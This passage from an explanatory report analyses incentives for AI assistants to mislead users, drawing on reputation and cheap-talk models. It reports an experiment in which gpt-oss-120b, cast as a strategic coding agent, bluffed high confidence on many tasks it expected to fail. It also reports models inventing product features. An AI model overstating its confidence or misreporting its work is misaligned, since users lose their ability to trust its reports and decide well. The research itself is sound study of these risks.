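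Users can see the label but not whether the answer above it is independent. Separating the two systems doesn't guarantee independence, because a provider could also favour advertisers when it trains the model. An outsider could still test the promise by asking 1,000 shopping questions before a boot maker starts advertising and 1,000 afterwards. If the share of answers that recommend its boots rose from 30% to 33%, that could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions each time, the same rise would almost certainly be a real change. The tester would also have to track brands that did not advertise, in case an update to the model had caused the rise.

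A newer ad format does put a paying business in the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A user who knows that a boot maker sponsors the agent also knows which way its advice is likely to lean, but not how often it recommends boots to people they don't suit. If the agent recommends the boots to everyone they suit and to one in seven people they don't, a user who was 30% confident that the boots would suit them should become 75% confident after a recommendation. If it recommends them to half of the people they don't suit, the same user should become only 46% confident.

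## Repeated use and the threat of leaving

A provider that has made no commitments may still avoid misleading people because it wants them to come back. Someone who buys unsuitable boots on an assistant's advice may ask a different assistant next time. The provider then loses the future sales, fees or advertising revenue it would have earned from that customer. Whether this loss is enough to keep the provider honest depends on how much the future business is worth and how likely the customer is to find out that the advice was misleading.

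### When future business outweighs a single gain

Suppose a provider earns v in each period from a user who trusts it. It can gain an extra g once by misleading the user, but the user detects the falsehood with probability d and, if so, leaves for good. The discount factor δ is how much one unit of payoff in the next period is worth now. It includes the chance that the user will still be there, so it falls if users become more likely to leave for other reasons.

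Misleading the user puts at risk everything the provider would earn from the next period onward, which is worth δv/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

$$g \le \frac{\delta\, d\, v}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g+d\,v}.$$

A provider that would not gain from one lie would not gain from a series of them either, because it faces the same choice each time. The table illustrates the condition with v = 1 and g = 2. Its last column gives the number of periods, counting the current one, that the relationship must last on average if users drifting away is the only reason for discounting.

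| Detection rate d | Smallest δ that sustains honesty | Periods the relationship must last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 201 |

The threat of losing future business can therefore deter false claims about opening hours much more easily than poor medical advice. For the threat to work at a detection rate of 0.0045, the value used earlier to illustrate poor medical advice, the relationship would have to last about 445 periods.

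Late detection also weakens the threat. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, found that participants sometimes changed their trust in an answer only after trying the advice or consulting other people, websites or models. Suppose δ is 0.97 and d is 0.1. If users who detect a lie leave in the next period, the expected loss is 3.2, which is more than the gain of 2. If they don't find out and leave until 20 periods later, the provider earns money from them in the meantime, and the expected loss is only 1.8, which is less than the gain.

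Even a patient provider won't necessarily be honest. If users expected every provider to lie, they would ignore all claims, and no provider would have any trust to protect. The babbling equilibrium therefore still exists under repeated use.

### Honest mistakes and forgiveness

Honest providers also make false claims. Suppose that an honest provider is wrong at rate ε, and that users leave after any error they detect because they can't tell a mistake from a lie. The relationship is then worth

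$$V = \frac{v}{1-\delta(1-\varepsilon d)}.$$

The user leaves with probability εd after an honest claim and with probability d after a lie. A lie therefore raises the chance of losing the user by d(1 − ε), and honesty pays if

$$g \le \delta\, d\,(1-\varepsilon)\,V.$$

Mistakes weaken the threat in two ways. They shorten the relationship, so the provider has less to lose, and they make honesty less effective at keeping the user. With δ at 0.96, d at 0.1 and the same v and g as before, the expected loss from lying is 2.4 if the provider never makes mistakes. It falls to 2.04 at an error rate of 5% and to 1.74 at 10%, so the provider does better by lying. If the provider is wrong a third of the time or more, it will lie no matter how patient it is.

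Users can reduce the damage by forgiving some errors. Suppose δ is 0.99, d is 0.1 and ε is 5%. If users leave after every error they detect, an honest provider loses a user to a mistake about once in 200 periods. If they forgive three errors in four, this happens only once in 800 periods, and the threat is still just strong enough to keep the provider honest. If they forgive nine in ten, the provider does better by lying.

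Counting errors can work better than forgiving them at random. For example, a user could leave after detecting two errors within 20 claims. At the same rates, an honest provider would fail this test in about 0.5% of 20-claim runs, and a provider that always lied would fail in 61%. But a provider that lied only occasionally would usually pass.

### Paying for answers that somebody has verified

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply this reasoning to companies that buy answers from AI models and resell them. Each reseller chooses a model and a price, which users can see. In every period it also decides how much effort to spend on verifying answers, which users can't see. With effort e, the error rate is

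$$\varepsilon(e)=\varepsilon_0\exp(-\beta e),$$

where ε₀ is the model's own error rate and β measures how well verification works. Users leave after any false answer. If effort costs c(e) and keeping the user is worth V to the reseller, it will make the effort only if

$$c(e)\le \delta\,[\varepsilon(0)-\varepsilon(e)]\,V.$$

Here g is the money saved by skipping verification. If δ is 0, the right side is 0, so the reseller makes no effort. Competition then pushes the price down to what the reseller pays for the model.

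If δ is high enough, resellers verify, but they have to charge more than their costs, because a reseller that made no profit from a user would lose nothing if the user left. Competition lowers the price only until the profit from each user is just large enough to make verification worthwhile.

Users also differ in how much a false answer would hurt them. Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that effort rises with the share of users with high stakes, because the service with the highest average value to users then includes more verification. They therefore expect services in markets such as law and medicine to be more reliable and more expensive.

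Their numerical example has an error. With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95, effort levels off at about 1.97, where the paper puts the error rate below 0.02. For the cheaper of its two models, which is wrong 20% of the time without verification, the stated formula gives

$$0.20\times\exp(-0.7\times1.97)\approx 0.050.$$

Even the better model, whose error rate starts at 13%, would be wrong about 3.3% of the time. Getting the cheaper model's error rate below 2% would take an effort of about 3.3.

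The paper's other formulas suggest why effort levels off there. With the cheaper model, the price at that effort is 0.87, almost exactly what the service is worth to users with low stakes. Any more verification would make it too expensive for them, and both groups must accept the same contract.

The most important assumption is that users notice every false answer. When errors go unnoticed, verification becomes harder to sell to the people who need it most. If users noticed only one false answer in ten, for example, the reseller would have to charge 2.40 instead of 0.87 to make the same effort worthwhile. Even users with high stakes would refuse to pay that much, because the service is worth only 2.35 to them.

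### Do users leave after errors?

People become less willing to use a tool after seeing it fail, but the effect can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

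The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the same failure rate to continue and cared only about average earnings, a try would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 to them. Its value would have fallen by $0.20, but bids fell by only $0.06. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made them cautious even when it had done well. They also saw every failure, unlike users of real assistants.

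Outside the laboratory, users often keep trying. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects users' conversations with language models and their accounts of how those conversations went, people sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones. Some gave up on the task. One frustrated participant went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well, so the provider lost only part of this person's business.

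Switching to another assistant is easy for many people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users recruited mainly through technology forums, and 82.4% of those who gave complete answers used at least two assistants. Hallucination was the most common complaint. Another survey, described in BetaNews' *Half of consumers experience AI bias*, found that 27% of respondents had switched chatbots because of performance. Poor performance could also mean slow or unhelpful answers, so this figure doesn't show how many people left because of false claims.

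Many users stay despite their doubts. In *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey by the security company F-Secure, 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes how people work to reconcile an assistant's known flaws with their continued reliance on it. If the alternatives seem equally unreliable, a user gains little by leaving.

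Easy switching makes the threat of leaving more credible, but it also means that users leave honest providers for other reasons. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, gained users rapidly and then levelled off within weeks. Some of these models drew users away from competing ones. If 5% of users left in every period just to try something new, δ could be at most 0.95. At a detection rate of 0.1, that would be slightly too low to keep the provider in the first example honest. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes groups of early users who stay with a model through its updates, and such users are worth more to an honest provider.

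A provider may also lose little when a user gives up on a task. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) models a subscription service whose users pay a fixed fee, while the provider pays for computing each time a user tries again. If frustrated users are unlikely to cancel, the provider can gain by making its models slower so that people use them less. The threat of leaving depends on the risk that users will cancel, so a user who complains but keeps paying poses little threat.

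### When users punish caution

Users may also leave when an assistant declines to answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records from 15 models to compare conversations in which a model refused a request with conversations in which the same model answered an almost identical one. Refusals reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 comparisons precise enough to judge. The other six showed no clear effect.

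These were refusals of potentially risky requests, and people may resent such refusals more than an admission of ignorance. Ending a conversation is also different from abandoning a provider. But Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, found something similar over a longer period. In 36 students' messages from December 2022 to January 2024, statements about what ChatGPT couldn't do hurt continued use at least as much as errors did.

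This can give a provider a reason to guess. Suppose a model is 50% sure of an answer and users detect one error in ten. A guess then has only a 5% chance of losing the provider that user. If "I don't know" would drive the user away more than 5% of the time, guessing is the better strategy for the provider, as it was for models on tests that gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Ammari and colleagues also found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Students who received apologies may have been those who cared enough to point out errors. But if apologies do bring people back, they weaken the threat of leaving, because a provider can easily apologise whether or not it intends to improve.

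### AI users that don't punish sellers

Software may increasingly make the choice. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets, including some in which the same four experts and four consumers met for 16 rounds. In some of these repeated markets, consumers could recognise each expert and remember how their own purchases had turned out.

Selfish experts did not become honest when consumers could recognise them. They almost always planned to give consumers with a big problem the cheap treatment, which would not solve it. Consumers kept coming back once prices were low enough. The four consumers together earned an average of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise the experts, compared with $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

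When the experts had no stated objective, however, consumers earned $184 with recognisable experts and $103 without them, and the experts cheated slightly less often, though still most of the time. The effect of reputation was therefore inconsistent, and Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent cheating to consumers who did not enforce honesty. A shopping agent that considers only the current price would protect its owner poorly, even if it remembered every past purchase.

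### Who is the same sender?

The threat of leaving depends on tomorrow's sender being the same as today's, but one product name can cover several senders. Mahmood gives the example of GPT-5, which sends harder questions to a slower reasoning model and others to a fast one. Kireyev had to separate three dated versions of GPT-4 and check that each set of records came from only one of them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how even a model whose weights anyone can download may behave differently depending on which company runs it. The study also found that older versions remain popular, with DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together receiving 32% of the requests it charted, more than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2.

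A track record predicts the answers of only the exact model version that earned it. In an analysis of incentives, however, the relevant sender is whoever loses money when the user leaves, so a company that replaces its model every few months still has a reason to protect its reputation.

Withdrawing a product can remove this reason to be honest. Erlei and Meub explain why, using the 16 rounds of their study. In the last round, a selfish expert has no future business to protect, so it cheats. Consumers expect this whatever happens in round 15, so honesty in round 15 earns the expert nothing. The same argument applies to round 14 and every round before it. If a company has announced when it will close a product, only its other products or its next one can give it future business to protect.

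A company that can return under a new name has even less to lose from being caught. Suppose δ is 0.97, users detect half of all lies, and v and g are still 1 and 2. If a user who detects a lie leaves forever, the company's expected loss from lying is about 16. If the company can return under a new name and regain the user's trust after three periods, the expected loss is only 1.4, which is less than the gain of 2, so the company does better by lying.

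In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study this problem in markets where AI agents sell services under identities not tied to a real person or company. In their model, an agent earns fees on its business, and a good reputation brings it more. At any time, the agent can instead steal part of the money entrusted to it, damage or abandon its identity, and carry on.

A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. If reputations change slowly and agents don't have to pay a deposit, theft becomes more tempting as reputation grows whenever

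$$T > \frac{F}{1-\delta},$$

where T is the share of the business that the agent can steal and F is its fee as a share of the same business. The right side is the value of collecting the fee forever. With the paper's main values, T is 0.7 and F is 0.06. If δ is 0.9, the future fees are worth 0.6, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. If δ is 0.95, they are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more cautious.

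Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally less attractive to an agent if it then has to start again under a new identity than if it keeps its old one. An agent that keeps its identity gets a bad rating that everyone can see, but its long track record continues to attract business. This comparison assumes that a new identity starts with almost no reputation; if users readily trusted newcomers, starting again would be little punishment.

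The market can also require a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. In the model, deposits generally make theft profitable in fewer situations. They also tie up honest agents' money, so those agents gain less from additional business and spend less on quality. The best deposit is therefore just large enough to prevent theft.

### Learning from other people's bad experiences

A user who never detects an error can still leave because someone else detects one. If each of 300 users has an independent 1% chance of noticing that an assistant secretly favours a sponsor, the chance that at least one notices is 95%. If that person publishes the evidence and one in ten of the others leave as a result, the effective detection rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.1. In the first example, the discount factor needed for honesty then falls from 0.995 to 0.95.

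This works best when the provider misleads many people in the same way. If one person finds out that an assistant was wrong about a hydrangea, another still can't tell whether its legal advice to them was wrong. Benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring how often a model makes false claims in general. Someone who has never caught an assistant guessing can look up how often it guessed wrong on a test such as AA-Omniscience. But the test covers only questions whose answers the testers know.

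Press reports reach people who would never look up a benchmark. Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, for example, described a BBC test of chatbots' accuracy and experiments in which people accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. Personal recommendations matter too. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, word of mouth was the most important reason for choosing DeepSeek, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. A provider could therefore lose several customers if one user tells friends about a bad experience.

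Marketplaces can collect complaints systematically, but complaints are an unreliable guide to honesty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product descriptions for competing sellers. Even when instructed to be honest, the models invented most of the features they added. The marketplace had no information about which claims were true except complaints, some of which satisfied buyers had filed by mistake.

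When a strict penalty lowered a seller's rating after every complaint, honest sellers kept only 91% of their sales. They kept all their sales when the researchers ignored complaints up to slightly above the level expected from mistakes. The researchers also made the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because they assumed buyers check trusted sellers less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives this assumption some support, because people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

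The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending them to other sellers. The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest when a drop in their rating also triggered a note telling them to reconsider the possible cause. If the note stayed in their instructions, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Merely explaining how complaints, ratings and sales were linked had much less effect. A lost sale makes a language model more honest only if something, such as a note or further training, connects the loss to what the model wrote.

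Ignoring some complaints also lets sellers mislead some buyers without penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled buyers complain, and the marketplace ignores complaints from up to 7.5% of buyers. A seller can then mislead one buyer in ten and go unpenalized. This share grows as the two complaint rates move closer together, until the marketplace can no longer tell from complaints who is lying. For example, if hydrangea owners all blamed the frost, a marketplace could collect thousands of their reports and still learn nothing about the pruning advice.

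## Reputation when honesty and ability are both uncertain

A hydrangea owner who traces a summer without flowers to an assistant's advice still doesn't know whether the assistant misled them or made an honest mistake. A dishonest assistant might answer accurately until the stakes are high, while an honest one that knows little about shrubs may be reliable on other subjects. Economists first studied reputations for honesty and ability largely in separate models, and a paper from October 2026 combines them.

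### Telling the truth until it matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know the sender's motives. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), the sender is either a friend or an enemy, the two sides meet repeatedly, and the receiver can verify the information at the end of each stage. An enemy wants the receiver to choose badly, but it can still gain by telling the truth for a while because its first lie will expose it.

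Suppose an enemy gains 1 by misleading the user about a bag of fertiliser and 20 by misleading them about a greenhouse, which they will ask about next. With a discount factor of 0.9, lying about the fertiliser gains 1 but gives up a later gain worth 18 today. The enemy therefore tells the truth about the fertiliser and lies about the greenhouse.

While an enemy waits for a large question to lie about, the user gets good advice but learns less about its motives than the accurate answers suggest. Suppose the user is 60% confident that the assistant is a friend. If every enemy would tell the truth about fertiliser, an accurate answer leaves that confidence at 60%. If half of them would lie, an accurate answer raises it to 75%. The user can therefore detect an enemy with small questions only if it is too impatient to wait for a large one.

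### Honest mistakes as cover

A false answer proves that the sender is an enemy only if a friend would never give one. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move asset prices. Honest gurus are sometimes wrong, so a dishonest guru can mislead investors repeatedly without anyone becoming certain that the guru is dishonest.

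Suppose an honest assistant answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A dishonest one has equally good information but reports the opposite of what it believes on a quarter of the questions, so it is right 65% of the time. A wrong answer is only 1.75 times as likely to come from the dishonest assistant as from the honest one. If a user starts out 50% confident that the assistant is honest, one wrong answer lowers that confidence to 36%, and three right answers bring it back above 50%.

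Even if the user learns the truth after every question, it takes roughly 75 answers, including about 19 lies, before they are 99% sure that the assistant is dishonest. If it lies on only a tenth of questions, it takes about 440 answers and 44 lies. (These figures are an illustration with fixed lying rates, not an equilibrium of the model.)

If users never learn the truth, even an endless series of answers may not show them whether the source is honest or its claims are correct. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, consider a sender who receives many signals about one fact, each 75% accurate. An honest sender passes them on, and a malevolent one reverses them. If three quarters of the messages indicate that a drug works, either the drug works and the sender is honest, or it doesn't work and the sender is malevolent, and more messages won't help users tell which.

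Someone who started out 80% confident in the sender and undecided about the drug would end up 80% confident that it works. Someone equally confident in the sender who gave the drug only a 20% chance would end up at 50%. Cheng and Hsiaw find that letting receivers pay to check the facts does not make senders more truthful, because only some receivers choose to check. If senders also care about seeming honest, more types of sender tell the truth, but communication can also break down where it would otherwise be partly informative.

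### Why a reputation for honesty fades

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a sender that is not honest by nature cannot keep a reputation for honesty forever if receivers see only noisy evidence of what it did. In their basic model, one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player is either a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type, which pursues its own payoff.

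If the committed type always tells the truth and the normal type copies it perfectly, both produce the same record, so outcomes don't change what users believe about which type they face. But if outcomes can't change the normal type's reputation, it has no reason to keep copying. It therefore has to misbehave at least occasionally, and over time users can identify it from its record.

The temptation to lie grows as users become surer of the assistant's honesty. In the example of the assistant that lies on a quarter of questions, a wrong answer lowers belief in its honesty from 50% to 36%, but only from 99% to 98.3%. One lie therefore barely hurts a trusted sender's reputation, though many eventually reveal its type. Cripps and colleagues note that the dishonest senders in Benabou and Laroque's model also reveal themselves in the long run. Some doubt still remains at any particular date.

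The theorem requires that every outcome be possible whatever the sender does, and that users can learn how it usually behaves by observing enough outcomes. The behaviour that earned the reputation must also be something the normal type would not choose in a single encounter. If users could see every lie, a permanent reputation would be possible, because the first lie would reveal the sender's type and could end the relationship. Under the theorem, a patient sender can still profit from its reputation for a long time before it fades, but users who arrive late may get worse service.

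Finally, the sender's type must stay the same. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations require something that keeps renewing the uncertainty, such as occasional changes of type. Replacing a model might do this for an AI provider. If users can't be sure the new version behaves like the old one, they have a reason to pay attention to its first few answers, which gives the provider a reason to make them accurate.

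### Wanting to look well informed

An assistant that doesn't want to mislead anyone may still distort its answers to appear knowledgeable. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who doesn't care what the receiver does and wants only a reputation for accuracy. The receiver hears the report, later learns the truth, and compares the two. In the basic model, the expert doesn't know their own ability.

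Suppose 80% of hydrangeas are safe to prune, and the assistant's reading of a description is right 70% of the time. When it reads a description as "not safe", the plant still has a 63% chance of being safe because most hydrangeas are, so the assistant is more likely to look right if it says "safe". It therefore says "safe" about every plant, and users learn nothing from its answers.

The original owner needs at least 75% confidence to prune, so an honest warning would have saved this plant from being cut. Honest answers would be worth 0.38 per question to that owner, compared with 0.20 for always pruning. The assistant loses this value even though it has no preference about whether the owner prunes.

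With two possible states and two possible signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the expert can be honest only if its signal is at least as reliable as a guess based on the prior. Here that means an accuracy of at least 80%. An assistant that is right 70% of the time could be honest about a kind of plant if between 30% and 70% of those plants were safe. An assistant's concern for its reputation therefore makes its warnings least credible when they would be most surprising.

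When the answer lies on a continuous scale, such as the amount of fertiliser a plant needs, full honesty is almost always impossible. An extreme recommendation looks like the result of a bad reading, so in the paper's main examples the expert is tempted to move its report toward what the receiver expects. A receiver who foresees this can't recover the exact reading. *Professional Advice*, a related paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, finds that the expert can convey at most two distinct messages in equilibrium. The assistant could credibly say that a plant needs more fertiliser than usual, but not how much more.

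In these equilibria, a rational receiver's beliefs are correct on average but less precise than the expert's own. The expert doesn't necessarily gain from the vagueness, because if its payoff is proportional to its perceived ability, it earns the same on average in every equilibrium. Payments that depend on the report could restore honesty, much as proper scoring rules can during training.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. The experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

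Competition can remove the incentive to give expected answers. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between an expert and a "quack" who knows nothing. Their main application is a person comparing answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant facts. The judge knows enough to rule out some wrong answers. When both answers seem possible, she favours the more extreme one, which cancels the advantage of a safe, moderate answer and allows the expert to tell the truth.

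If the judge tossed a coin instead, the temptation to give moderate answers would return. The result also requires exactly one speaker to be the expert, and it describes the best equilibrium for the judge, not the only one. The uninformed chatbot still makes up answers, which follow the same overall distribution as true ones in the simplest version and lean toward what the judge finds plausible in some others.

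### When following advice hides the result

Ottaviani and Sørensen's receiver always learns the truth, but in practice what users learn can depend on whether they follow the advice. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) gives the example of an adviser who warns that a project will be difficult. If the team responds with a more intensive method that works whether or not the project is difficult, success doesn't show whether the warning was necessary. In the paper's model, an adviser may hold back a project to make a later team more likely to choose the intensive method, which reveals less.

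*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) combines this problem with uncertainty about both honesty and ability. In its example, a software engineer works with an AI coding agent that reports high or low confidence on each of a series of feature requests. After each report, the engineer either does the work herself, which always succeeds, or delegates it for a fee. If she does the work herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

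The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it. Its *ability* is the share of tasks that are easy for it. An honest agent reports high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most fees. The engineer starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and updates both after every round.

A single report can move beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. Suppose every strategic agent always claims high confidence. An agent that reports low confidence must be honest, but it also finds its task hard, which suggests that it is less able. Suppose also that two thirds of agents find 80% of tasks easy and the rest find 20% easy, so average ability is 0.6. If half of all agents are honest, a report of low confidence raises the engineer's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 100% and lowers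 the agent's expected ability from 0.6 to 0.4.

### How much bluffing a user can tolerate

At the paper's settings, the engineer gains 1 from success, loses 0.5 in effort if she does the task herself, and loses 0.1 if she delegates it. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 1 − (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.6.

As an illustration, let the agent succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Write A for its expected ability and H for the chance that it is honest. If every strategic agent bluffs, high reports come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents, so

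$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{high report})=\frac{0.9A+0.2(1-A)(1-H)}{A+(1-A)(1-H)}.$$

This is at least 0.6 when

$$\frac{A}{(1-A)(1-H)}\ge\frac{0.6-0.2}{0.9-0.6}=\frac{4}{3}.$$

Arghal and colleagues call the left side the *trust index*. It compares high reports from easy tasks with bluffs about hard ones.

| Expected ability A | Chance of honesty H | Trust index | Success expected without a report | Success expected after a high report |
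|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 55% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 41% | 44% |

If the agent has an ability of 0.6 and a 50% chance of being honest, the engineer delegates after a high report. She would also have delegated without any report, so the main benefit comes from low reports, which only honest agents send and which keep her from delegating hard tasks. If the agent's ability is 0.5, a high report changes her decision because it raises the expected success rate above 60%. A high report can therefore be useful even when every strategic agent bluffs. If the agent has an ability of 0.3 and a 20% chance of being honest, a high report is still informative, but the engineer does the work herself.

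### Why honest reporting breaks down

If the engineer expects every agent to be honest, she takes any task with a high report to be easy. Easy tasks fail 10% of the time whoever does them, so she puts a failure down to bad luck, and it doesn't affect the agent's reputation. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence and collect the fee without risking its reputation, and the high report even makes it seem more able.

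Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in either period of their two-period game. Their proof covers only equilibria whose final-period play cannot be improved for both sides at once. In the last period, the agent has no future business to protect, so it bluffs whenever its report affects delegation. In the first period, its choice depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure.

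Suppose every strategic agent bluffs. If the agent with an expected ability of 0.6 and even odds of honesty fails after a high report, the engineer's belief in its honesty falls to 14%. She would expect its next high report to lead to success only 56% of the time, so she would not delegate to it again. If she had started out 80% sure of its honesty, that figure would be 64% and she would delegate to it again, so a strategic agent with that reputation always bluffs.

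An agent with a less secure reputation has to compare the two fees. Let w be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − w the weight on the second. (The paper writes δ for w, although δ usually stands for the value of the future.) If it bluffs on a hard task, it earns the first fee and has a 20% chance of succeeding and keeping the second. If it reports low confidence, it gives up the first fee but appears honest and is sure of the second. When the engineer expects every strategic agent to bluff, bluffing pays if

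$$w+0.2(1-w)>1-w,$$

which holds when w is above about 0.44. Two equally valuable rounds with an ordinary discount factor would give a w of at least 0.5. A smaller w makes sense only if the second round stands for a longer future.

Below the threshold, the agent bluffs on some of its hard tasks. If strategic agents stopped bluffing, the engineer would again blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty. An agent can also gain by hiding an easy task, but only in equilibria where the engineer treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. For that to happen, she must think more than half of agents are strategic.

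### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would bluff by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability, that it would earn 0.10 whenever the user delegated, and that its true chance of success was either 85% or 15%. They varied the user's beliefs about honesty and ability, as well as the weight on the first round, for 100 combinations in all. For each combination, the model faced an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times.

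The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail. A high report was therefore about 1.8 times as likely on an easy task as on a hard one. If half of the tasks were easy, a user who knew these rates would expect a success rate of 59.6% after a high report, just short of the required 60%. A low report was about 26 times as likely on a hard task as on an easy one.

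The table compares the model's bluffing with the theory. Its columns give the weight w on the first round. The threshold at these success rates is about 0.46.

| Agent's reputation | Share of hard tasks | w = 0.05 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | Measured | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lost after a failure | Measured | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
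| | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too low for reports to matter | Measured | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The averages in the second group match closely partly by coincidence. Below the threshold, the equilibrium bluffing rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once w passed the threshold, as the theory predicts for this group, but it also did so in the first group, where the theory predicts that it would bluff every time.

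The model held back from bluffing partly because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model's stated estimate of the chance of acceptance averaged 68%. When the second fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. When its own figures gave the two reports different payoffs, it chose the one with the higher payoff 95% of the time. A better understanding of the user could therefore have made it bluff more.

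The bluffing rate depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across the five prompts whose results the researchers use. The headline figure is the lowest of these. All the results come from one experiment with one model, which gained nothing from the fees. The main prompt also stated that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability". The model may have bluffed because the role seemed to call for it, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same model would overstate its confidence to a real customer. It does show that having access to its true chance of success was not enough to make the model report it.

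### Confidence on real questions

In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. Arghal and colleagues gave it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some several times, for 1,088 comparisons. For each comparison, it answered the question once in response to a plain request and once as an agent in the game, and stated its confidence both times.

| | Plain request | In the game |
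|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Stated confidence also rose by 3.5 points. The researchers could not find out why accuracy fell. Shortening the game's prompt, allowing longer answers and removing the instruction to reason did not eliminate the drop.

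The larger problem for users is that stated confidence became less useful for telling which answers were right. In the game, 56% of the model's reports claimed complete certainty. When strong and weak answers have the same stated confidence, users can't correct for the exaggeration as they could if it were constant.

### What the bluffing cost

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose over two rounds because of the model's behaviour. They measured the loss as a share of the *gains from delegation*, which is how much better a user would do with a fully honest agent than by doing every task alone. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, lost 68% of these gains on average.

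A user who knew how often the agent bluffed, and how common each type of agent was, could recover some of this loss by delegating less often. But 71% of the loss remained, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to choose well. Out of every 100 units of possible gain, the naive user kept 32 and the informed user kept about 52. No user who had only the reports and past results could gain the other 48.

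These figures depend on behaviour that nobody measured. The experiment recorded only the first round, so the researchers assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, as they would in equilibrium. The second round accounts for two thirds of the naive user's loss. The researchers also applied a high-ability agent's bluffing rates to low-ability agents, although the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often in a smaller test that gave it a low-ability role. Using the high-ability rates makes the estimated loss somewhat too high.

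Greater ability reduces the harm because fewer confident reports concern hard tasks. If every agent is strategic, a naive user is better off without them until about 64% of agents have high ability. Even if all of them do, the user loses 36% of the possible gains. Knowing how agents bluff can also hurt a user who underestimates their ability. When more than about 73% of strategic agents are highly able, a user who knows about the bluffing but has outdated beliefs about ability turns down so many tasks the agent would have completed that they do worse on average than the naive user.

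## Deployment feedback: when user reactions train the model

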